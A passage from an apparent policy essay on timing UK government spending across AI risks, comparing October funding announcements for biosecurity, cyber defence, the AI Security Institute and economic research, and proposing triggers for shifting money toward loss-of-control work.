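Loss of control has no diffusion lag because the danger could begin inside the company that built the model. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, a two-year project to control such a system should have started before the group published the forecast. If the system arrives in 2035, the latest start is 2033. Disagreement about when general ability will arrive therefore matters a great deal to this part of the portfolio, although it barely affects the first two rows.

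For risks that have already begun, funding should go first to work that produces results within months, then to longer projects that limit the risk in later years. If design tools could plausibly reach a hazardous level of capability in 2030, a long project to address them should start now. Dangers that require AGI can have a smaller budget for research and monitoring, which the government can increase if forecasts put AGI sooner.

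The British government's October announcements happen to resemble such a portfolio. They include £165 million for the whole biosecurity initiative (WAM, *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026), £130 million for cyber defence and £120 million for the AI Security Institute (Eastern Eye), and £23 million for an institute that will study AI's economic effects (Reid, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, 2026). Reid's article prints euros, but the government's figures are in pounds.

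| Purpose | New money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | £165 million | 38% |
| Cyber defence | £130 million | 30% |
| Testing advanced models | £120 million | 27% |
| Economic effects | £23 million | 5% |

More than two-thirds of the government's new money goes to the two fields where developers have already declared dangerous capabilities. Over a quarter goes to an institute that could notice a threat from general ability before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived. But the government has not said that it chose these shares by comparing dates, and new money alone doesn't show how much it already spends on each risk.

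A portfolio also needs rules for moving money between risks. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long AGI timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. For automated research, Anterola and colleagues instead propose measuring the usual rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend, because no single route to harm would account for the whole danger. Either trigger could prompt a government to spend more on loss-of-control risk while the expert panel's median for AGI was still 2050. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews would be too slow if such changes came in the late 2020s.
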